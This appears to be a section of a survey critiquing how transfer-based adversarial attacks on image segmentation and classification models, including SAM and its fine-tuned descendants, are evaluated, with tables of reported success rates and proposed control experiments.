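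Evaluators can match other measures in the same way. One is LPIPS, a distance between the features that a trained network computes for two images. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared their own attack on image classifiers with one that limits LPIPS instead of the largest pixel change. They set the other attack's limit to 0.0258, the LPIPS distance of their own attack's images.

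Whether to compare attacks at equal noise levels depends on the question. If the threat model limits only the largest change to any pixel, an attacker may change every pixel by that amount, so SegTrans's extra noise is allowed. But testing Song and colleagues' explanation based on context requires a comparison with an attack that makes equally large changes.

The budget affects how much attacks appear to differ in success rate. *Shared Vulnerabilities* tested seven attacks on ImageNet classifiers, with ResNet-50 as the source and three networks of other designs as targets. The success rates below are averages over the targets and include only images that all the models classified correctly before the attack.

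| Attack | Success at 16/255 | Success at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| OPS | 71.9% | 14.3% |
| BFA | 51.4% | 6.9% |
| AWT | 50.2% | 8.1% |
| MEF | 49.4% | 8.6% |
| P2FA | 30.2% | 5.5% |
| FAP | 17.1% | 5.7% |
| PGD | 6.2% | 2.8% |

OPS leads PGD by 66 points with the larger budget and by 12 with the smaller one. BFA falls from second place to fourth.

*Shared Vulnerabilities* argues that common tests with a budget of 16/255 overestimate transfer, because such large changes may destroy image content that any network needs. The lower success rates at 4/255 don't prove this, since a tighter limit weakens every attack. PGD fooled the targets on only 6.2% of images with the same 16/255 budget, which counts against the idea that large changes alone are enough to fool them, though PGD may have used less of that budget than the other attacks.

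A control experiment in which the evaluator swaps the perturbations between images and tests the targets again would separate the two effects better. The swapped perturbations keep their size and texture but no longer fit the images they are added to. Any damage they still do comes from general distortion or from patterns that work on many images. In segmentation, Song and colleagues' test with Gaussian noise serves a similar purpose, although such a test is informative only if the noise is as large as the attack's perturbations.

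### The source as an uncontrolled variable

Many comparisons use one or two sources, and the choice can affect the result as much as the attack does. Gu and colleagues tested dynamic scaling from three sources against the same target, DeepLabV3 with ResNet-101 on VOC:

| Source | Plain attack | Dynamic scaling | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCN, VGG16 | 41.19 | 23.70 | 17.49 |
| PSPNet, ResNet-50 | 38.98 | 18.57 | 20.41 |
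| DeepLabV3, ResNet-50 | 22.58 | 13.64 | 8.94 |

The plain attack from DeepLabV3 did slightly more damage than dynamic scaling from FCN. A paper could therefore rank the two attacks wrongly if it ran its own from the better source. When both attacks use the same source, dynamic scaling always does more damage, but the improvement ranges from 9 to 20 points depending on the source.

To estimate how much an improvement depends on the source, an evaluator can treat the sources as a sample. With K sources, let d_k be the improvement from source k, d̄ the mean improvement and s the standard deviation of the d_k. A 95% confidence interval is

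$$\bar d \pm t_{K-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{K}}$$

where t comes from Student's t distribution. For the three sources above, the mean is 15.6 points, s is 6.0 and t is 4.30, so the interval runs from about 1 to 30 points. These sources are not a random sample of networks, so the interval is only a guide, but it shows how little three sources establish about the next one.

Even the random weights a model starts training with can matter. The evidence comes from image classification. In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, Katzir and Elovici trained 102 copies of VGG19 that differed only in their initial weights on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs in ten classes. They used two copies as sources and 100 as targets. For each of 100 photographs, they made 100 adversarial examples per source, matching each example from one source with one from the other made with identical attack settings.

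Attacks from the two source models had the same outcome, success or failure, in 80% of cases. Agreement fell to 27% after the researchers removed the examples for which neither source fooled any target. Removing these shared failures can only lower the figure, because each one counted as agreement. Still, two nearly identical sources often fooled a given target with different images.

This doesn't show how much a benchmark score would vary, because two sources could fool a target on different images and still have the same average success rate. For segmentation, the direct test would be to train the same source five or ten times from different initial weights, keep the target fixed, and report the standard deviation of the target's mIoU. If the encoder starts from downloaded weights, only the head starts at random, so the evaluator should also try separately pretrained encoders.

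### Ordinary and defended sources

Training the source to resist attacks can have a much larger effect, though this evidence also comes from classifiers. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) evaluated nine attacks on 181 models, some ordinary and some defended. The table shows by how many percentage points four attacks, with a budget of 8/255, increased the error of defended CIFAR-10 targets.

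| Attack | Ordinary source | Defended source |
|---|---|---|
| OPS | 4.61 | 10.12 |
| Admix | 4.25 | 15.56 |
| PGN | 3.74 | 16.02 |
| VNI-FGSM | 3.40 | 17.19 |

Changing the source model reverses the ranking of these four attacks. Anyone who compared them using only ordinary sources would have chosen OPS, which is the weakest of the four when the source is defended.

The best result with a defended source, 17.19, is 3.73 times the best result with an ordinary one, 4.61. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that benchmarks that use only ordinary sources have underestimated transfer attacks by up to this factor. The factor for ImageNet, 2.15, comes from a game-theoretic calculation in which the attacker chooses both the attack and the type of source, and the defender sometimes deploys an ordinary model to remain unpredictable.

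Both factors concern attackers facing defended models. Against ordinary targets, ordinary sources worked much better on average than defended ones. On CIFAR-10, they raised the error by 71 points, compared with 22 for the best of the three defended sources. On ImageNet, the figures were 33 and 8.

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) reached a different conclusion about ordinary targets in *Defense That Attacks*. They compared ImageNet classifiers trained in the standard way with versions trained on adversarial images. They generated the perturbations with MIG, which combines momentum with gradients averaged along a path from a black image to the real one. Each entry is the targets' average accuracy over 32 pairs of models, so lower numbers mean stronger transfer.

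| Source | Adversarially trained targets | Standard targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Standard | 48.09% | 32.88% |

Here attacks made with the adversarially trained sources work better against both kinds of target, though by only 6 points against standard ones. The budget may explain the conflict, since Awad and colleagues allowed changes of up to 16/255, while Fenaux and colleagues allowed up to 4/255 on ImageNet. Many small changes have no effect on adversarially trained networks, so misleading them takes larger and more recognisable patterns. If the budget is big enough, these patterns may also mislead other networks.

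A result from *Shared Vulnerabilities* fits this explanation. At 16/255, PGD fooled ordinary targets on an average of 6.2% of images when the source was an ordinary ResNet-50, and 78.5% when it was a Swin-B trained to resist attacks. The 78.5% average includes an ordinary Swin-B target, which shares the source's architecture, but the other three targets average 72.8%. The two sources differ in architecture as well as training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the defence. Running each source at 4, 8 and 16/255 would show whether the more effective source changes as the perturbation budget grows.

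Segmentation papers mostly use a budget of 8/255, which lies between these two, so neither finding about ordinary targets carries over directly. The warning about defended targets deserves more attention. Gu and colleagues attacked two adversarially trained segmentation models using only ordinary sources. Since defended sources had a larger effect on classifiers, these results may understate the danger to the two models.

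### What carries over from classification benchmarks

Using the same code reduces some of these problems but doesn't remove them. Wang and colleagues published their implementations in the TransferAttack framework, which *Shared Vulnerabilities* used for its own tests. Both studies generated perturbations on ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255 and tested them on ViT and Swin, two kinds of Transformer, but their success rates differed widely.

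| Attack | ViT, Wang and colleagues | ViT, *Shared Vulnerabilities* | Swin, Wang and colleagues | Swin, *Shared Vulnerabilities* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPS | 90.6 | 65.0 | 96.3 | 67.2 |
| MEF | 68.4 | 33.8 | 88.3 | 43.8 |
| AWT | 60.0 | 39.2 | 81.3 | 46.4 |
| BFA | 52.7 | 30.6 | 82.3 | 52.2 |
| P2FA | 43.7 | 16.2 | 83.2 | 33.4 |
| FAP | 16.0 | 11.2 | 32.6 | 15.4 |

OPS ranks first and FAP last in both evaluations, but the order in between differs. On Swin, P2FA is third in one and fifth in the other. One known difference is that *Shared Vulnerabilities* kept only images that every model had classified correctly, while the success rate in Wang and colleagues' benchmark counts any wrong label, including mistakes a model would have made without the attack. Different versions of the networks probably matter too. A small lead in one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that an attack is stronger,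 even when the attack code is the same.

Filtering out mistakes made before the attack is harder in segmentation, because models mislabel some pixels in almost every clean image. An evaluator could compute an additional score over only the pixels that all models labelled correctly on the clean image. This score excludes existing errors but favours easy regions, such as the middle of large objects, so it should accompany the ordinary mIoU.

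Wang and colleagues also warn against comparing attacks that change different parts of the procedure. Some attacks change the update rule, some transform the image and others replace the loss, and an attacker can combine all three. In their benchmark, the attacks that transform the image use momentum by default, so beating plain PGD would not show what the transformation contributes. In segmentation, too, a new loss should be compared with the old one under the same update rule and transformations.

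Wang and colleagues also recommend using the current default weights in torchvision, a widely used library of vision models. Its developers released new ResNet weights trained with stronger data augmentation, which makes the networks more robust. A segmentation paper should name the exact weights files for both the pretrained encoder and the final network, because a default can change with the next release.

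They also recommend saving adversarial images in a standard format before testing them, since attacks usually reach a target as image files. Many experiments instead give the target unrounded values. Rounding to 8 bits matters little when a value has moved by exactly 8 levels, but a limit of 0.03 equals 7.65 levels, so rounding to the nearest level can push a value over the limit. Rounding also erases any change smaller than half a level. DAG's original perturbations typically changed a pixel by only 0.8 of a level, so saving them could remove or distort much of the attack. Papers should also specify the file format, because PNG preserves the rounded values exactly while JPEG discards fine detail.

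Their last recommendation is to report how much computation each attack uses. Attacks with the same number of steps can require very different amounts, because some compute several gradients per step. SegTrans takes 10 steps with five masked copies each, or 50 gradients per image, while PGD with 10 steps needs 10. The gap is larger in Gu and colleagues' comparison, where the plain attack on a ResNet source takes 5 steps and dynamic scaling takes 1,000. They note that researchers in the field care less about efficiency than effectiveness. A plot of the target's mIoU against the number of gradients would show which attack is better for an attacker with limited time.

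Rankings of attacks on classifiers don't carry over to segmentation. Wang and colleagues ran their experiments on classifiers and discuss segmentation only in a short review of methods. BSR was among the strongest image transformations in their experiments, but it did badly on segmentation models until Liang and Pun corrected the labels. An attack borrowed from classification therefore needs to be checked on segmentation models before it can serve as a baseline.

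## Targets that differ strongly from the source

Researchers mostly test whether attacks transfer between similar models, such as two convolutional networks that learned the same classes from the same images. Fewer experiments use a target with a different kind of architecture, a defence against attacks, a different task or different training data. Attacks transfer less well in most of these experiments, but how much less depends on what the two models still share.

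### Convolutional and Transformer networks

A convolutional network such as a ResNet combines neighbouring pixels through small filters, while a Transformer can relate distant parts of the image from its first layers. On Cityscapes, Park and colleagues used four networks with ResNet encoders to attack SegFormer and Mask2Former, whose encoders are Transformers. When the source is PSPNet with ResNet-50, PGD lowers the mIoU of PSPNet with ResNet-101 from 65.65% to 18.80%, but SegFormer's only from 60.58% to 48.92% and Mask2Former's only from 68.24% to 59.66%. FSPGD almost completely destroys the ResNet-101 network's segmentation, while both Transformers keep more than two thirds of their clean score.

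In Park and colleagues' scores, FSPGD's gains from ResNet sources are mostly larger on ResNet targets than on Transformers, although they write that the gains are most pronounced when the source is convolutional and the target is a Transformer. NI-FGSM is the strongest of the eight other attacks in all 16 pairs with a ResNet source, and FSPGD's average lead over it is 9.6 points on ResNet targets and 4.4 on Transformers. PSPNet with ResNet-101 is an exception, as FSPGD lowers Mask2Former to 36.91% with this source, about 10 points lower than with any of the other three.

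FSPGD's settings may explain part of its weakness on Transformers. Park and colleagues tested on convolutional targets to choose which ResNet layers FSPGD attacks, so the two Transformers are the closest thing to held-out targets in their evaluation.

They also ran the attacks in the other direction. The table gives relative drops in mIoU, calculated from their scores, for two of the ResNet networks.

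| ResNet network | Transformer | PGD, ResNet to Transformer | PGD, Transformer to ResNet | FSPGD, ResNet to Transformer | FSPGD, Transformer to ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet, ResNet-50 | SegFormer | 19.2% | 53.7% | 31.8% | 84.4% |
| PSPNet, ResNet-50 | Mask2Former | 12.6% | 39.0% | 30.7% | 75.9% |
| DeepLabV3, ResNet-101 | SegFormer | 17.6% | 43.0% | 34.3% | 67.2% |
| DeepLabV3, ResNet-101 | Mask2Former | 11.3% | 28.0% | 31.1% | 61.3% |

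In every row, the Transformer's perturbations damage the ResNet at least about twice as much as the ResNet's perturbations damage the Transformer. Perturbations also transfer poorly between the Transformers. From SegFormer to Mask2Former, the drop is 29.0% under PGD and 41.5% under FSPGD, which is less than SegFormer's perturbations cause on either ResNet network. The two Transformers are therefore not as closely related as ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. Neither Transformer is robust in general, since PGD lowers SegFormer to 1.06% and Mask2Former to 0.45% when it uses each model's own gradients.

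The ResNet networks may simply be fragile. DAG perturbations computed on Mask2Former barely affect Mask2Former, which falls from 68.24% to 65.59%, but they lower PSPNet with ResNet-50 from 64.62% to 30.69%. PGD perturbations from the same source lower PSPNet to 39.41%. Because DAG exposes little weakness in Mask2Former that could transfer, these ResNets probably lose accuracy under many kinds of perturbation. Adding random noise of the same size to the images would show how much of the damage is unrelated to the source.

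### Defended targets

The most common defence is adversarial training, which adds adversarial images to the training data. Gu and colleagues tested two networks trained this way on VOC. The table gives the networks' mIoU in percent under attacks from two ordinary source models, with a fixed image size and with random resizing.

| Defended target | Clean | FCN source, fixed | FCN source, resized | PSPNet source, fixed | PSPNet source, resized |
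|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet, ResNet-50 | 73.46 | 67.66 | 66.89 | 65.70 | 64.41 |
| DeepLabV3, ResNet-50 | 71.42 | 60.67 | 58.99 | 59.48 | 57.58 |

The strongest of these attacks, in the last column, reduces the undefended versions of the same two networks to 2.07% and 2.56%. The defence lowers scores on clean images by 5 to 7 points. It also removes most of the difference between attacks. Random resizing improves the attack by about 20 points on several ordinary targets, but by less than 2 points on either defended target.

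Park and colleagues tested two defences, standard adversarial training and DDC-AT (dynamic divide-and-conquer adversarial training), a version designed for segmentation. They used two ResNet-101 sources and four targets per defence. Averaging over the eight pairs for each gives these drops in mIoU:

| Attack | Standard training: mean drop | Range | DDC-AT: mean drop | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
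| PGD | 5.0 | 4.0 to 7.6 | 3.6 | 2.1 to 5.2 |
| FSPGD | 10.4 | 2.7 to 24.5 | 5.9 | 1.8 to 10.5 |

For comparison, FSPGD lowers the scores of undefended ResNet-50 networks on VOC by 67 to 69 points with the same two sources. Park and colleagues cite a loss of nearly 16 points on PSPNet with ResNet-50 as evidence that FSPGD can get past standard adversarial training. The largest loss in this test is 24.5 points, on PSPNet with ResNet-101, when the source is DeepLabV3 with the same encoder. Elsewhere the paper excludes pairs that share an encoder, but half of the pairs here share one.

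FSPGD isn't always the strongest attack on a defended network. With PSPNet with ResNet-101 as the source, it leaves one defended DeepLabV3 at 67.02%, while plain PGD leaves it at 62.27%. (The results for RP-PGD from this source are identical to those for PGD in all eight columns, which is probably a copying error.)

Another of their experiments shows how much a target's training can affect its score under attack. They trained PSPNet with ResNet-50 on images from one attack and tested it against others. The table's headings are ambiguous, but on the reading that fits the paper's conclusions, a network trained on PGD images scores 39.68% under transferred PGD and 23.89% under FSPGD. Trained on FSPGD images, it scores 55.35% and 53.06%. The table gives no clean scores for these networks, so the network trained on FSPGD images may be robust, or it may score little more than 55% on clean images.

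All the sources in both papers are ordinary networks, so an attacker with a defended one might do more damage.

### Prompts as a further unknown

Segment Anything (SAM) doesn't assign classes. A user supplies a prompt, such as a point or a box, and the model returns a mask of the object there. It has three parts, which Xia, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models*, write as

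$$\text{mask} = D\big(E(x),\, P(p)\big)$$

where E is the image encoder, P the prompt encoder and D the decoder that combines their outputs. The attacker controls the image x, but someone else chooses the prompt p, usually after the attack. A perturbation that hides a dog from a click on its body may not hide it from a click on its paw.

*Unsegment Anything by Simulating Deformation* (Lu, Yang and Wang, 2024) uses a picture of a black dog to show that a perturbation computed for one prompt can have little effect with another. Lu, Yang and Wang computed perturbations for a point on the dog's body, a point on its paw, a box and the text "the black dog", then tried each with the other prompts. The point and box perturbations had little effect on the mask from the text prompt, and the text perturbation had little effect on the mask from the box prompt. These are illustrations, not measured rates,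 but they explain why a score for the prompt used in the attack can be as misleading as a white-box score, and why an evaluation needs test prompts that the attack never used.

Only the decoder combines the image with the prompt, so an attack on the encoder's features needs no prompt. Lu and colleagues' method, UAD, first finds a warped version of the image, then searches for a small perturbation that gives the original image features similar to those of the warped version.

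### Transfer within and beyond the SAM family

Lu and colleagues computed most of their perturbations on SAM-B, the smallest of the three original SAM models, and the rest on other source models. They tested the SAM-B perturbations on SAM-L, SAM-H and FastSAM, a faster convolutional model for the same task. Each table cell gives the mIoU under attack, followed by the share of masks with an IoU below 50%.

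| Source | SAM-B | SAM-L | SAM-H | FastSAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM-B | 51.53 / 43.89 | 66.07 / 26.44 | 68.96 / 23.42 | 28.83 / 69.95 |
| SAM-L | 61.67 / 35.65 | 55.41 / 28.50 | 68.98 / 23.37 | 31.27 / 63.23 |
| SAM-H | 61.06 / 35.69 | 63.92 / 24.32 | 63.31 / 25.85 | 30.60 / 64.59 |
| SAM-B and SAM-L | 50.54 / 44.18 | 59.67 / 26.88 | 68.35 / 23.81 | 27.36 / 71.38 |

The attack leaves more than half of the masks with an IoU of at least 50% even on SAM-B, the source model. Attacks on semantic segmentation usually reduce the source model's accuracy to almost zero, so a small gap between source and target is weaker evidence of transfer here. SAM-H loses only 5.65 points more to perturbations computed on SAM-H itself than to those computed on SAM-B, partly because the attack is weak even when computed on SAM-H.

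FastSAM has the lowest scores under attack, although its architecture differs most from those of the source models. This result matches the strong transfer from Transformers to ResNets on Cityscapes, since SAM's encoders are Transformers. But the scores don't measure the drop from clean performance, and FastSAM may have a lower clean score to begin with.

Which source is better can also depend on the measure. With SAM-L as the target, attacks made on SAM-H result in a lower mIoU than attacks made on SAM-B (63.92% versus 66.07%), but attacks made on SAM-B leave more masks below 50% IoU (26.44% versus 24.32%).

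Methods that improve transfer between semantic segmentation networks do little to improve the UAD attack. Momentum raises the mIoU of SAM-L from 66.07% to 67.79%, and adding random input transformations raises it to 70.19%, so both weaken the attack. On FastSAM, momentum improves the attack by 1.4 points.

UAD did not transfer to SEEM, another promptable model. Lu and colleagues hypothesize that this is because SEEM was trained on COCO, a dataset with class labels, which may give its features information that SAM's lack. Another possible explanation is that SEEM is a different network from SAM.

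A target derived from SAM is much easier to attack. *Practical Region-level Attack against Segment Anything Models* (Shen, Li and Wang, 2024) tests an attack designed to work wherever the user clicks within a region on several SAM variants, including lightweight ones. HQ-SAM's mIoU dropped sharply at a budget of 8/255, while MobileSAM's stayed higher. HQ-SAM adds a small module for finer masks to SAM's weights, so an attacker with SAM already has most of the target's weights.

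Newer versions of SAM also change the task. SAM 2 follows objects through a video and keeps a memory of earlier frames. *Vanish into Thin Air* (2025) argues that attacks on SAM cannot be applied directly to SAM 2 because of the change from images to video and the new architecture. SAM 3 also accepts noun phrases as prompts and marks every object that fits the description.

In *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) attack SAM 3 with one perturbation for all images and prompts, under a budget of 10/255. They optimise it on images from SA-CO and test it on three other datasets. Because they compute the perturbation on SAM 3 itself, "transferability" in their paper mostly means success on new images and prompts. The table gives SAM 3's mIoU on video before and after the attack.

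| Dataset | Point prompts | Box prompts |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 85.29 to 6.29 | 88.28 to 39.62 |
| MOSE | 69.12 to 8.17 | 75.15 to 25.20 |
| DAVIS | 69.73 to 7.89 | 88.14 to 41.13 |

With the same perturbation, the same model produces far better masks from a box prompt than from a point prompt, perhaps because a box already shows roughly where the object is. With text prompts, mIoU falls from 68.48% to 0.00%, but Zhou and colleagues measured this only on SA-CO, the dataset used to build the perturbation. This result therefore doesn't show that text is the weakest kind of prompt.

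An attack method can work on a new model even if the perturbations it produced for an older model don't. When Zhou and colleagues took a method designed for SAM 2 and re-optimised it on SAM 3, it lowered the average video mIoU from 77.74% to 29.83%, while their own method lowered it to 18.33%. They also report that perturbations computed on one SAM 3 model harm others, but the models they tested (SAM 3, SAM 3.1 and EfficientSAM3) are closely related. They warn that their attack may not generalise to SAM, SAM 2 or conventional segmentation networks, because it targets the part of SAM 3 that decides whether an object is present.

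### Hidden descendants of a public model

Many developers fine-tune SAM, which means training it further on their own images. The fine-tuned model and its training data may be private, but anyone can download the original SAM. Xia and colleagues tested whether access to the original is enough to attack a fine-tuned model. Their source is the public SAM encoder, and their attacker knows neither the target's task nor its training data.

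The three targets segment organs in CT scans, shadows, and camouflaged objects such as animals that blend into their surroundings. Their developers left most of the encoder's weights in place and trained small additions, called LoRA modules or adapters, along with a new decoder. The budget is about 10/255, with 10 steps. For CT scans, the score is the Dice coefficient, which for a predicted region A and a true region B is

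$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A|+|B|}$$

For a single mask, a Dice of 40.83% corresponds to an IoU of about 26%. The shadow score is an error rate, so higher values mean a stronger attack. The structure score for camouflaged objects (COD10K dataset) measures how well the predicted shape matches the true one.

| Attack | CT scans, Dice | Shadows, error rate | Camouflage, structure score |
|---|---|---|---|
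| None | 81.88 | 1.43 | 0.883 |
| MI-FGSM | 40.83 | 4.31 | 0.372 |
| ILPD | 33.65 | 4.40 | 0.366 |
| BSR | 25.7 | 5.20 | 0.414 |
| Xia and colleagues' attack | 5.22 | 12.46 | 0.360 |

Every attack does severe damage on camouflaged objects, and the new one has almost no advantage over the others. These images are ordinary photographs, like those SAM was trained on. CT scans are quite different, and the choice of attack matters a great deal for them. The shadow model still labels most pixels correctly under all four attacks.

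The shadow and camouflage models have the same encoder size and adapter type, so the difference between them probably comes from the task and images. Xia and colleagues also measured how far the perturbations moved the encoder's features. Under MI-FGSM, the shift was almost as large on the camouflage model as on the source, but much smaller on the shadow and CT models.

They explain the loss with the chain rule. Suppose the encoder has m modules in sequence, J_i is the derivative of module i in the public model, and H_i is the change that fine-tuning makes to it. The direction that the attacker follows differs from the best direction for the target in proportion to

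$$\prod_{i=1}^{m}(J_i+H_i)-\prod_{i=1}^{m}J_i$$

Small changes in many modules can add up to a large difference. The attack is designed to compensate for this by adding randomly weighted feature changes from earlier modules to its loss. This loss change alone lowers the CT model's Dice from 40.83% to 6.34%. A universal starting perturbation learned from 20,000 natural images lowers it only to 37.54% by itself.

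The attacker in this experiment knows the target's pretraining but has no access to its task, training data or final weights. Knowing the pretraining appears to help a lot. As a control, the researchers could take an encoder with unrelated pretraining, fine-tune it on the same CT scans, and attack it using SAM as the source model. If the attack still worked, the shared weights would matter less than they seem to.

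*SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures* (2025) also uses only SAM's encoder as the source. It reports a 12.7% improvement over earlier attacks, across three types of descendant model and five specialised datasets.

### Different training data and label sets

The clearest tests with unrelated data and labels come from image classification. In *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer ...?*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues divided 30 broad ImageNet categories into two sets of 15. They trained the source models on one set and the target models on the other, so the sources shared no images or classes with the targets.

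A targeted attack then has a problem, because the source has never learned the class that the attacker wants. The researchers first ran the target on clean images from the source's classes and recorded its predictions. If the target often labelled small vehicles as large vehicles, the attacker could use "small vehicle" in place of "large vehicle". This step takes a limited number of queries, though the researchers suggest that an attentive attacker could guess many of the matches.

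The comparison is between an attack on the source's output and one on its intermediate features, both with a budget of 16/255. In each pair of figures, the first is the percentage of images that the targets misclassified in any way, and the second is the percentage that they assigned to the chosen class. All figures are averages over six targets.

| Chosen class | Stand-in class | Output attack | Feature attack |
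|---|---|---|---|
| Large vehicle | Small vehicle | 26.3 / 6.2 | 75.8 / 65.3 |
| Dog | Spaniel | 27.6 / 13.8 | 75.4 / 69.2 |
| Beetle | Spider | 24.5 / 2.5 | 45.9 / 5.7 |
| Large vehicle | Boat | 25.2 / 1.1 | 59.9 / 2.1 |

The feature attack is much stronger in every row. Its success rate with the chosen class ranges from 2% to 69%, so a stand-in that the target model confuses with the right class does not guarantee success. Inkawhich and colleagues tuned the attack's layers using only models trained on the source's classes, so tuning on the target cannot explain the attack's greater strength.

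They also attacked models trained to recognise places, using sources trained on ImageNet objects. Of the 20 classes they aimed for, 8 existed in both datasets, such as "fountain", and 12 did not. Averaging their results for the feature attack gives:

| | Any error | Chosen class |
|---|---|---|
| Class in both datasets | 88.8% | 43.7% |
| Class only in the target's | 83.7% | 26.4% |

A class shared by the source and target models helps targeted attacks but makes little difference to untargeted ones, which most segmentation experiments use. This suggests that untargeted attacks on segmentation might still work when the two models have different label sets. However, the perturbation budget here was twice the usual one, and a classifier assigns only one label per image, whereas a segmentation model labels every pixel.

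Some evidence from promptable models fits this, though the failure on SEEM is evidence against it. SAM was not trained to label organs, yet perturbations computed with its encoder ruin the output of a CT model derived from it. *Attack-SAM* (2023) tests a larger difference, with an image classifier as the source and SAM as the target. Several masks disappeared in its example, but the paper calls the test preliminary and gives no success rate.

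A direct test on semantic segmentation seems feasible. A source trained on Cityscapes can't compute the usual loss on images labelled with VOC's classes, but a feature loss like the main one in FSPGD needs no labels. Researchers could compute the perturbation on the Cityscapes network and score the VOC network against VOC's annotations. To separate the effect of the training data from that of the architecture, they would also need a second source with the same architecture, trained on VOC.

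### Deployed systems

Papernot and colleagues attacked commercial image classifiers in 2016. No published experiment appears to have measured how much transferred perturbations lower the accuracy of a deployed segmentation system.

The closest test of such a target is a small check by Shen and colleagues. They computed perturbations on the public SAM with a ViT-B encoder, uploaded a few hand-picked images to an online SAM service and inspected the masks by eye. The attack affected the service's output, but not at every point in the region they chose. A few selected images can show that an effect exists, but not how often it occurs. Because the service offers SAM itself, the target was probably closely related to the source.

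A private segmentation system could differ from the public models in its encoder, training images, classes and preprocessing at once, whereas most laboratory tests change one or two of these. The combined effect of these differences on an attack may not equal the sum of their separate effects. To measure the combined effect, researchers would need the operator's permission, a set of images chosen in advance, and the system's output on each image before and after the attack.
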